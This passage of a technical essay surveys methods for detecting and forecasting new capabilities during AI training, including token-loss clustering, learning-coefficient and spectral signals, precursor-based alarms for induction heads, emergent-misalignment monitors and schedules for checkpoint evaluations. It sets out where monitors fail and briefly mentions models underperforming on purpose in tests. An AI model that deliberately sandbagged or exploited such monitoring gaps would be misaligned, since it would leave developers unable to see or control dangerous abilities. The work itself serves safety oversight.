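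Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter model already predicted almost perfectly and sorted them into 400 clusters. One cluster contained numbers that continued different numerical sequences. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, though usually one that the model predicted for the same reason each time. They also introduced the distinction that motivated POLCA, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. Most tokens appeared to be polygenic, but their clustering assumes that tokens are monogenic, and they describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. Another drawback for monitoring is that the method starts from tokens the model has already mastered.

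A newer method measures susceptibility, which is how strongly each attention head (a component that draws on earlier text) responds when a given token in context becomes slightly more common in the data. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated this for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found 510 clusters. The clusters often group tokens by function rather than spelling. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must" and "should" share a cluster.

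*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked susceptibilities across checkpoints of a very small model and found a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens. The structure developed in much the same way in runs with different random seeds. However, the skill was modest, and the researchers found it by inspecting maps of completed runs.

### One number for the whole model

Other methods reduce the state of the network to one number and look for changes in it. The best studied is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Take all nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the current loss. As *ε* shrinks, the volume *V* of this region shrinks roughly as a power of *ε*, and the exponent *λ* is the coefficient:

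$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

For example, if a model has two weights *u* and *v* and its loss is *u*² + *v*², the region is a disc with an area proportional to *ε*, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip with a width proportional to the square root of *ε*, so *λ* is ½. A higher coefficient means the data determine more of the model.

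In a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings *w* around the checkpoint *w*\*, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how far their average loss lies above that of the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here *ℓ*<sub>n</sub> is the loss on *n* samples of text, and *β* sets how strongly the sampling prefers low loss.

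Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate in a language model of about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model's structure and behaviour. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed the pattern-copying induction circuit. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

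The coefficient fell during one of the stages in which the induction circuit was forming, so a monitor has to watch for decreases as well as increases. Hoogland and colleagues expect the curve to distinguish only large-scale changes, such as when a model starts learning from context. A narrow dangerous skill could be as invisible in the coefficient as in the average loss. The coefficient also doesn't identify what changed, so someone still has to investigate each change it reveals.

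Estimating the coefficient is harder in bigger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how it learned to close nested brackets. With the usual settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When they restricted the sampling enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate reflected only the assumptions built into the sampling.

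They therefore measured the curvature around each component of the network directly. Changes in curvature correlated with changes in how much the component mattered for the task (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure would be of little use for identifying which component, or which skill, was developing.

Spectral signals are another kind of summary, calculated from the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix that changes during training. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) builds this matrix from about ten to thirty recent weight updates and tracks the gap between the few strongest directions of movement and the rest. The paper studies grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to solve new examples long after memorising its training data. Changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay,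 a setting that keeps weights small, and in one of 24 runs without it. The models had at most 124 million parameters.

This signal is attractive because it doesn't require choosing any text, but it may reflect the general phase of training rather than a new skill. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) tracked a similar ratio in a model trained on children's stories. The ratio rose, levelled off and collapsed in a common pattern across four random seeds. Anyone monitoring this signal would need to know how a new skill changes that pattern.

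Hennick and Corlouer proposed other spectral warning signals and tested them on four kinds of transition. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare their signals with simpler ones. Howe's own label-free spectral signal failed a confirmation test.

### Searching while the run continues

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how AI models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include POLCA among the tools for detecting transitions. But they stress that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, since researchers usually study a mechanism after it has formed and trace it back through saved checkpoints.

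POLCA is a retrospective method that clusters curves from the whole run, applies directions found late in training to earlier checkpoints, and finds the greatest acceleration after the run has finished. A live version could use only the directions and curves available so far, but it would still have to wait *Δ* steps to date a change. This wait can be short: in the addition experiment, *Δ* was a hundredth of the run, which would be one day in the invented run. The harder problem is that the tokens must form a recognisable cluster before most of their drop is over, and Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test how early such clusters form.

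The gaps between checkpoints are a more serious obstacle. The addition model processed about 5,000 tokens between measurements and the English model about 1.6 million, compared with 100 billion in the invented run. POLCA estimates the change in loss from the slope and curvature at the start of each interval, and both could change completely over 100 billion tokens. The monitor can check for this by comparing the measured change in loss with the sum of the contributions from the directions it tracks. A large difference would mean either that the estimate had failed or that the weights had mostly moved in other directions.

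Kangaslahti and colleagues say the two main difficulties in scaling up are checkpoint frequency and the compute needed to find the Hessian directions. Each direction has one number for every weight in the model, and finding it requires repeated calculations on weights spread over many machines. Using the directions afterwards takes less compute. To estimate the slopes, the monitor could shift the weights slightly along each direction and measure the losses again. With 10 million validation tokens, 50 directions and 100 checkpoints, this would require predicting 50 billion tokens, half a percent of the number in the training run.

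The clustering settings would also have to change. In the English experiment, a cluster needed at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, or 2.4 percent. A skill that affects one token in a thousand would contribute about 13 tokens to such a sample. The algorithm also measured density over a fifteenth of the tokens, so a larger sample alone would not make a rare skill visible. Allowing much smaller clusters would help, but more clusters would then arise by chance.

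Nobody yet knows how many of those there would be, because Kangaslahti and colleagues did not apply POLCA to a capability-blocked run. Their arithmetic task would make this easy to test. One could train a model only on sums without carries, evaluate it on sums with carries at each checkpoint, and count how often a convincing "carrying" cluster appears anyway.

Someone must then work out what each cluster means. Gordon and colleagues had a language model write labels for their 510 clusters and reviewed them by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90 percent of their tokens. Automatic labelling therefore seems feasible for simple patterns, but a dangerous skill may connect passages that have little in common on the surface.

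### Using old clusters in a new run

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by doing the computationally demanding search after one run and using its results in the next. The developer would cluster the validation tokens of the finished run, label the clusters and save each cluster's list of tokens. During the new run, each list would serve as an ordinary slice, with a baseline and an alarm threshold. Monitoring these slices would require no Hessian, and the developer could spend weeks interpreting the clusters before the new run began.

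No published study appears to have tested this, but some findings make it plausible. Token losses changed at similar points in the repeated runs by Chang and colleagues. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens into clusters using a 14-million-parameter model, and found that models of up to 1.4 billion parameters still responded in similar ways to the tokens within a cluster, though they did not necessarily learn those tokens at the same time.

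The plan could miss a skill like carrying in the addition experiment, which was visible only in the projected losses. The ordinary loss curves of tokens with and without a carry were hard to tell apart, so a slice of carry tokens might not stand out in the next run. The developer can't simply reuse the old directions, because a new run starts from different weights and the same direction would no longer mean the same thing. The plan should work best for clusters whose tokens' ordinary losses also fall together, which the developer can check in the finished run before saving the clusters.

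Clusters from earlier runs can provide slices for skills that nobody had thought of, but finding a skill that first appears in the new run still requires a new search.

### Training abilities to grow more gradually

A different response is to change the training so that there are fewer jumps to detect. The blog post *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities* proposes sorting training examples by the ability they require, adding up the loss *L*<sub>g</sub> within each group, and minimising the sum of the squares:

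$$L_{\text{grouped}} = \sum_g L_g^2$$

Because each group's loss is squared, a small improvement in a group with a loss of 3 counts three times as much as the same improvement in a group with a loss of 1. Training would put the most weight on whatever the model does worst, so abilities should advance more evenly. If this worked, a test of one ability would also give some evidence about the others.

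The proposal includes no experiment, and defining the groups still requires someone to foresee which abilities matter, which was the original problem. An alternative in the post is to cluster examples by their gradients and recompute the groups as the model changes. But there is no principled way to choose the number of groups. If the groups are too broad, narrow abilities can still jump, and if they are too narrow, each covers only a trivial task. Another version replaces fixed groups with a singular value decomposition, which lets an example belong to several groups in different proportions.

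Squaring also causes trouble when a group's loss has a high floor. A group full of names and random identifiers would keep getting extra weight in training, however good the model became. The developer would have to estimate each group's floor and subtract it before squaring.

A commenter on the post objects that abilities don't develop separately. Research from DeepMind found that the balance of common and rare classes in the training data affects whether a model learns from examples in its context at all. Regrouping the data could therefore suppress this ability instead of smoothing its growth. The commenter suspects that later fine-tuning on ordinary data might restore it quickly. A developer could then release a model that seemed unable to do anything dangerous, and the first person to fine-tune it would restore the missing abilities. The post's author agrees that this would be bad, and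 concludes that the strategy is brittle and could well reduce performance too much to be viable in a competitive world.

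## Forecasting an onset from signals inside the network

Loss slices and token clusters change only once prediction has improved, so an earlier warning has to come from a precursor. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used a known precursor to predict when small models would learn to copy repeated patterns, with a separate prediction for each training run.

Such work is hard to judge because an alarm can score very well without giving any warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using alarms that monitor a model while it writes rather than while it trains. The alarms were meant to catch responses that get stuck repeating themselves. Researchers usually score such alarms by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is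 perfect. A rule that only checked whether the response had hit the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every stuck response runs to the limit, but it could never have stopped one in time. Alarms reading different layers of one model all had an AUROC above 0.96, yet the best of them flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before the repetition as the worst.

An alarm that always sounds at the moment of onset perfectly separates the training runs that acquire the skill from those that don't, but it gives nobody time to act.

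### The copying circuit and its precursor

Suppose a text mentions "the Dursleys", and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, a model that can copy patterns predicts "leys", even if the name never appeared in its training data. It does this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

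An induction head can't do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the earlier "leys" and the new "Durs" initially share no information that could be used to match them. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies that information. It attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of "leys" also records that "Durs" came before. The induction head can then search for a position with that record. The previous-token head is therefore a precursor in the strict sense, since the later circuit uses its output.

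*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The average loss curve showed a visible bump. This is unusual for a single skill, but repetition is so common in text that this skill affects a large share of tokens. Predictions for some tokens got worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again when the text introduced Mrs Potter.

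One-layer models never formed the circuit. The researchers then changed the architecture so that every head could use information about the preceding token directly. With this change, one-layer models learned to copy, and deeper models learned to earlier than before. Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it, not that its formation caused the ability to develop. The architectural change is better evidence of causation because it shifted the onset.

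### How much the settings of a run determine

Part of the timing is predictable before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of tokens *N* at which induction heads start to form to the number of sequences in each batch, *B*, and the length of each sequence, *C*:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

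Doubling the batch size therefore means that the heads form after 55 percent more tokens but 23 percent fewer updates. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. However, the formula predicts the same onset for all runs with the same settings.

Real training runs with the same settings can learn a capability at different times, or not at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten random seeds of each of five Pythia models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence, and the others learned at very different points. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at every size from 160 million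 parameters upwards. The timing varied more than in the five runs by Chang and colleagues, where token losses changed at similar times, so people monitoring a run shouldn't assume that a capability will appear at the same point as in an earlier run.

To find the cause of the onset, Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. The earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, so it had lacked the right attention patterns. They describe these patterns as forming at the onset, but the experiment identifies only what was still missing just before it, and a precursor that could give warning could have been present well before that. Their checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, and they picked the heads whose insertion changed the answer most. If a head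 had formed earlier, inserting its pattern would have changed nothing, so they would not have picked it.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their random seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings on an artificial language. Passages in this language recur at varying distances, so the models had to copy them rather than memorise positions. The onset was the point where seeing a random sequence a second time improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats, at two measurements in a row. The alarm sounded when the previous-token score, a measure of how strongly the best first-layer head attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

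The onsets occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the training up to the onset. Spearman's rank correlation between alarm and onset was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the alarms occurred in exactly the same order across runs as the onsets.

For comparison, Howe tested an alarm based on the training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight, 2.077. The alarm's timing also had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the onset, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps late. It put the runs in the right order because the loss registered the onset as it happened. The timing of the models' first slight improvements at copying had a correlation of −0.03 with the onset, so extrapolating from that early behaviour would not have helped predict when the onset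 would occur.

Howe then used the alarm to forecast an interval for the onset, centered 975 steps after the alarm. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how far the onset typically fell from that center. This gave an interval of 150 steps either way, which contained the onset in all of the other 15 runs. All the onsets fell within a range of 1,750 steps, so a forecast made without the precursor, using only the midpoint of that range, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The precursor made the forecast about six times as precise, though the onset time did not vary much between runs.

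### Runs in which the skill cannot form

These figures don't measure how often the alarm goes off falsely, so Howe tested it on 15 capability-blocked runs. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so the models had no reason to learn copying, and five used single-layer models, which can't form the circuit. The alarm didn't go off in any of them. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061. This surprised Howe, who had predicted in writing that the precursor would form anyway. Looking at the previous token turned out to be useful only for copying in a language this simple.

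Howe therefore designed a harder test, using a language in which the previous token also helps predict the next one directly. In this language, a previous-token head lowers the loss even if the model never learns to copy. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A combined alarm fixed this problem. It sounds only if the previous-token score and an early behavioural sign of copying are both present at the same measurement. Neither signal was reliable alone in this language. The combined alarm never sounded in the ten blocked runs. In ten ordinary runs, it sounded a median of 1,900 steps before the onset, and the order of the alarms across runs exactly matched the order of the onsets.

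Real text probably resembles the harder language. The internal components a model would need to plan a cyberattack are likely to be useful for ordinary programming too, so they could form in a model that never becomes capable of an attack. A monitor who has tested an alarm only on easy blocked runs will underestimate how often it gives false alarms.

The samples are too small to justify Howe's description of the false-alarm rates as "certified". If an alarm stays silent in 10 independent blocked runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Pooling all 33 blocked runs in the project, with the appropriate alarm for each language, lowers that upper limit only to 9 percent.

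### Three blind tests and the 1.19 rule

For each of three further tests, Howe fixed the rule and every number in it and published them with a timestamp before training new models.

In the first test, Howe used a wider model and a language with less repetition, and the onset fell within the forecast interval in all 10 runs. In the second, Howe kept the original model but replaced the original language with another of the same kind, and the onset fell within the interval in 9 of 10 runs. The alarm came before the onset in all 20 runs, and none of the six blocked runs triggered it.

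Both tests used a fixed gap of 975 steps between the alarm and the onset. They succeeded by luck, because they changed the model and the language without much changing how long learning took. Howe next showed that halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At the lower learning rate, the onset would have come roughly 2,200 steps after the alarm, about 1,100 steps after the forecast interval ended.

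What stayed roughly constant was a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 percent of the time to onset, with a range from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. Turned around, this gives

$$t_{\text{onset}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with a forecast interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. Howe found this rule by looking at finished runs, so it needed a blind test of its own. At a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, the interval contained the onset in 5 of 5 runs, with actual ratios between 1.16 and 1.23. Five successes are encouraging, but they would not be very surprising even if the interval were right only 60 percent of the time, which would produce such a streak in one attempt out of 13.

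Nobody has explained why the ratio should be about 1.19. Howe hypothesizes that different things the model could learn compete for the same weight updates.

### Public models show the order but not the ratio

Howe also examined models that others had trained. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score in the five Pythia models tested had reached 0.37, but copying gave an advantage of only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats. OLMo showed the precursor at 8 billion tokens and met the onset criterion at 12 billion. OLMo-2 showed the precursor at 1 billion tokens, when it could not yet copy at all, and met the criterion at the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion.

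The precursor came before the onset in all three families, including in models with far more than two layers. But these checkpoints are too widely spaced to confirm the ratio, and the Pythia results are evidence against it. Howe reports that the alarm came one to eight checkpoints before the onset. Each early Pythia checkpoint is at about twice the training step of the previous one, so a lead of two or more checkpoints means that the onset came at more than twice the alarm time, well outside the interval from 1.11 to 1.36. The ratio may hold only for models and languages like the ones Howe trained.

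A skill can also fade. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model lost much of its copying circuit late in training, and its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

Howe produced the result alone, using one consumer graphics card. It concerns one harmless skill, and the forecasts were based on two-layer models. The timestamps are in Howe's own public repository rather than an independent registry. The code and data are public, so others can repeat the work cheaply, but no independent replication has appeared yet.

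### What the rule would give a monitor

Suppose, for illustration only, that the 1.19 rule held for a dangerous capability in the invented run, and that the onset came at 5 trillion tokens, on day 50. The alarm would sound at 5/1.19, or 4.2 trillion tokens, on day 42, giving the developer eight days' warning.

On day 42, however, the monitor would not know that the onset was coming on day 50. The interval from 1.11 to 1.36 would put it between day 47 and day 57, so a cautious developer would plan for less than five days. Because the warning is proportional to the time already spent in training, it also depends heavily on when the skill arrives:

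| Onset | Alarm | Lead | Forecast interval for the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 (1 trillion tokens) | Day 8.4 | 1.6 days | Days 9.3 to 11.4 |
| Day 50 (5 trillion tokens) | Day 42 | 8 days | Days 47 to 57 |
| Day 90 (9 trillion tokens) | Day 75.6 | 14.4 days | Day 84 to beyond the end of the run |

A two-week assessment started at the alarm would finish before the onset only if the onset came on day 88 or later. For skills that arrive earlier, the developer would have to pause the run or prepare the assessment in advance.

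The rule also needs a starting point to count from, which may be unclear in a long run. Suppose the developer adds a large amount of code to the training data on day 40, and an alarm for a coding skill sounds on day 42. The rule predicts an onset on day 50 if the developer counts from the start of the run, but less than half a day after the alarm if they count from the change in data. None of Howe's experiments changed the data partway through, so they give no reason to prefer either count.

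### Emergent misalignment: good detection with no lead

A signal from inside the network does not necessarily give early warning. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may start to recommend dangerous actions to someone who says they are bored. Emergent misalignment is a change in a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but it poses the same monitoring problem.

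The researchers chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each, they gave the original model instructions that embodied the trait and instructions that contradicted it, and took the average difference in its internal activity as the trait's direction. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted on other fine-tuning runs used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the actual share was above 6 percent.

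They tested the alarm on 36 held-out runs with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. In 24 of the runs, both the predicted and the actual share of misbehaviour crossed 6 percent. The alarm came early in 4 of these runs, late in 4, and at the same checkpoint as the actual crossing in the other 16, so the median lead was zero.

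Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a low-cost way to decide which checkpoints need full behavioural tests. It does this well. It flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe, and all five premature flags were in runs that later became dangerous.

The statistical model probably gave no advance warning partly because it was fitted to predict the share of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint rather than at a later one. De Negri and colleagues, by contrast, trained their alarms to respond to the 256 tokens before a repetition began. In two of three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition. Nobody knows whether predicting a later checkpoint would give advance warning of emergent misalignment, since that requires an internal change that precedes the misaligned answers.

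There are hints that a signal inside the network can precede the onset of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature linked to a toxic persona that became active when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25 to 75 percent. But this compares models fine-tuned on different mixtures, so it doesn't establish that the feature appears earlier within a single run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked the order of events within runs, with a checkpoint every five steps. On average, models had completed 93 percent of their learning on the narrow task before misalignment appeared. However, progress on the task is a poor warning sign because models also make such progress in fine-tuning that never causes harm.

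The phenomenon may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. An alarm calibrated on one set of fine-tuning data could therefore be tracking a property of that data.

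### How to score an alarm

With a single summary figure for each alarm, the differences in usefulness would be easy to miss:

| Alarm | Summary figure | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (Howe) | Rank correlation 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 blocked runs |
| Training loss (Howe) | Rank correlation 0.977 | 50 steps | Not reported |
| Combined alarm, harder language (Howe) | Rank correlation 1.000 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 blocked runs |
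| Seven traits (Nghiem and colleagues) | AUROC 0.989 | 0 steps | 0 of 12 safe runs |

The table needs to report the lead alongside the correlation because the second row would otherwise look as good as the first. A long lead can also be misleading, because it can come with more false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested an alarm for grokking that had an AUROC of 0.93 and a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in half of the 12 runs that never grokked. Lowering the threshold increased the lead to 1,774 steps and the false alarms to 11 of the 12 runs.

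*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports still longer warnings. Xu's signal measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. At slow learning rates, it rose with 90 to 97 percent of the time to grokking still remaining. But a signal that rises this early might mark a phase that every run goes through, whether or not it groks. In Xu's learning-rate sweep on one of the two tasks, 12 of 13 runs grokked, so there is only one run without grokking to check this against.

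The definition of the onset also matters. Howe initially defined it as the point where a run reached half of its highest value. An outlier late in one Pythia run then changed that run's onset after the fact. A monitor could not have used this definition during training, because the maximum is unknown until the end. An absolute criterion, such as 2 nats at two measurements in a row, avoids both problems.

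Finally, testers have to set the rule before they see the data. The grokking alarm of Wang, Ying and Kanamori caught four of five onsets with one set of random seeds. With another set, the same rule almost never triggered and caught none. Howe's label-free signal at first had a lead of 34,200 steps, but it then failed its confirmation test. Someone who adjusted the threshold after seeing each result could have reported success in both cases.

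For comparison, De Negri and colleagues also score random alarms set to the same false-alarm rate, which takes almost no extra work. If onsets tend to come late, even random alarms will usually precede them, so a useful alarm has to do better than chance.

### From copying to dangerous capabilities

Howe could forecast copying because earlier researchers had spent years figuring out how the circuit behind it works. No one has a comparable account of how a model troubleshoots a laboratory protocol or finds a flaw in unfamiliar software, so people monitoring training for these abilities don't know which internal structure to measure.

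Even a true precursor may be useless for predicting when a capability will appear. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked two kinds of attention head in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which help a model work out a task from a few examples, appeared at about step 16,000 and seem to develop from induction heads. If they do, the precursor appeared about one-sixteenth of the way to the onset. An alarm based on induction heads would go off near the start of almost every run without indicating when the later heads would form. A complex skill probably depends on many components, most of which form long before the skill appears, so a monitor would need to identify the one that forms last.

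Some components may form without warning. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how a single attention layer learns to attend to the previous token. With standard softmax attention, the pattern appears all at once, with "no precursor signal", whereas with a simplified linear form it develops gradually. If this carries over to real training, the previous-token head can help predict the induction head, but no earlier signal would help predict the previous-token head itself. The theory covers only a single layer, and it describes what a model learns from different amounts of data, not the course of one run. Still, it is a reason to expect some abilities to appear without any earlier internal sign.

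Changes to the training recipe can also make an alarm fail. In 466 grokking runs that Howe analysed before turning to language models, an alarm that combined several signals to limit false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. When Howe tested alarms fitted on ordinary runs against runs with altered training, this alarm's warning time collapsed. The alteration had disturbed the signals that kept its false alarms low. The trait-space alarm has a similar weakness. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to one 14-billion-parameter model, and still missed 16 percent after recalibration on that model's own data. Developers change their recipes with every generation of models, so an alarm needs to be tested again on each new generation.

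That testing is hardest at the frontier, where a developer usually has only one run of its kind. Howe needed 15 runs to calibrate the first interval and dozens more to test it. A capability-blocked copy of a frontier run would cost about as much as the run itself. The developer can instead train small models, some on filtered data so that the skill can't form. But it would then have to assume that the ratio between alarm and onset is the same in a model thousands of times larger, and the Pythia checkpoints give some reason to doubt that.

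Developers could partly test the method at full scale, without a second run, by forecasting the onsets of many harmless skills, perhaps fifty, during the large run. They would fix the rules beforehand and count how many onsets fall inside the forecast intervals. The results would not be independent, since one change to the learning rate could shift all the onsets together. Each skill would also need a known precursor, and very few skills have one at present.

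## Testing checkpoints while training continues

Few skills have a known precursor, so a monitor will usually have to test a checkpoint to find out what it can do. Losses and internal signals help the monitor choose which checkpoint to test and which ability to test for. But the most informative tests are slow, training continues while they run, and the model being tested is unfinished.

### From automatic tests to expert trials

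The tests that need the least computation can run at every checkpoint. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may track benchmark scores and perplexity throughout training as "leading indicators", and some have begun to build dashboards that would show a jump in real time. In the invented run, a daily test might have 5,000 questions with up to 2,000 tokens for each answer, or at most 10 million tokens, as many as the validation set. Generating a token takes more computing time than reading one, but the test would still use a tiny share of the day's computation.

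A low-compute test needs questions of graded difficulty so that it can measure progress both early and late in the run. For long tasks, the Forum mentions partial credit for single steps, which lets the monitor measure the success rate per step before the model can complete a whole task. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, since the test setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

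Fuller tests let the model work on long tasks with tools, such as searching for a weakness in a practice computer system. These tests should run on a schedule, with extra runs after an alarm. Each attempt can take hours, so a test includes only a few, and a few failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

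Expert trials come last and measure how much a model helps people, for which automatic tests give only indirect evidence. Anthropic describes one in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 working hours, spread over three days, to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

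Recruiting such people and grading their work takes far longer than the three days. The Forum says that simulating a whole attack is extremely resource-intensive, and suggests developers might run these simulations periodically rather than for every model.

### How far apart the tests can be

A developer can schedule the fuller tests by date, in response to alarms, or by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, each unit of computation used with that method counts double.

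The power law is a reason to space tests by compute. Each time compute quadruples in the invented run, the reducible loss shrinks by 34 percent, so tests a factor of four apart are separated by equal proportional drops in that loss. But this spacing leaves a long gap late in the run. If the last test falls on the final checkpoint, at 10 trillion tokens, the one before it falls at 2.5 trillion tokens, on day 25, and nobody tests the model during the three quarters of the run in between. An ability that arrived on day 30 would be in the saved weights for 70 days before anyone tested for it.

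| When the developer tests | Tests from day 10 on | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever compute has quadrupled | 2 | 75 days (7.5 trillion tokens) |
| Whenever compute has doubled | 4 | 50 days (5 trillion tokens) |
| Whenever compute has grown by 25 percent | 11 | 20 days (2 trillion tokens) |
| Every 10 days | 10 | 10 days (1 trillion tokens) |

For about the same number of tests, the longest gap between tests is half as long under the fixed schedule as under the 25 percent rule. That rule makes tests more frequent early in training, when the model is weakest and its checkpoints are least worth stealing.

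Effective compute is more useful when the training recipe changes. Suppose a better data mixture makes every token after day 25 worth two. Effective compute then quadruples by day 62.5 instead of day 100, so the test happens earlier. But developers have to estimate that factor of two, and a single figure may not fit every skill. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, changing the mixture sped up learning far more on arithmetic than on real text, so a model could learn a narrow dangerous skill much faster than the overall loss suggests.

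Developers should test checkpoints on a fixed schedule and run extra tests when an alarm goes off. Testing only after alarms uses no resources when there are none, but it misses any ability that emerges without an alarm, so the developer can't learn how often that happens. A fixed schedule limits how long a missed ability can go unnoticed.

Once a scheduled test has found an ability, the developer can date its onset without testing every saved checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the possible range, discarded the half that the result ruled out, and repeated this on the other half. For a 75-day gap with daily checkpoints, this takes at most seven tests. The method works only if the model keeps the ability once it appears. This was true for their tasks, but not for the copying circuit that faded in the smallest Pythia model. Once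 the developer knows the date, they can identify which stored checkpoints need stronger protection and look for signals that should have raised an alarm.

### Results describe an older model

If a developer tests a checkpoint every *s* days and each test takes *d* days, the longest possible delay between an onset and the result that reveals it is

$$\text{delay}_{\max} = s + d$$

and the average delay is *s*/2 + *d*, if the onset is equally likely on any day. With tests every 10 days that take two days each, the result comes up to 12 days late and 7 days late on average. With a two-week battery of tests on the same schedule, during which the run processes another 1.4 trillion tokens, these figures rise to 24 and 19 days.

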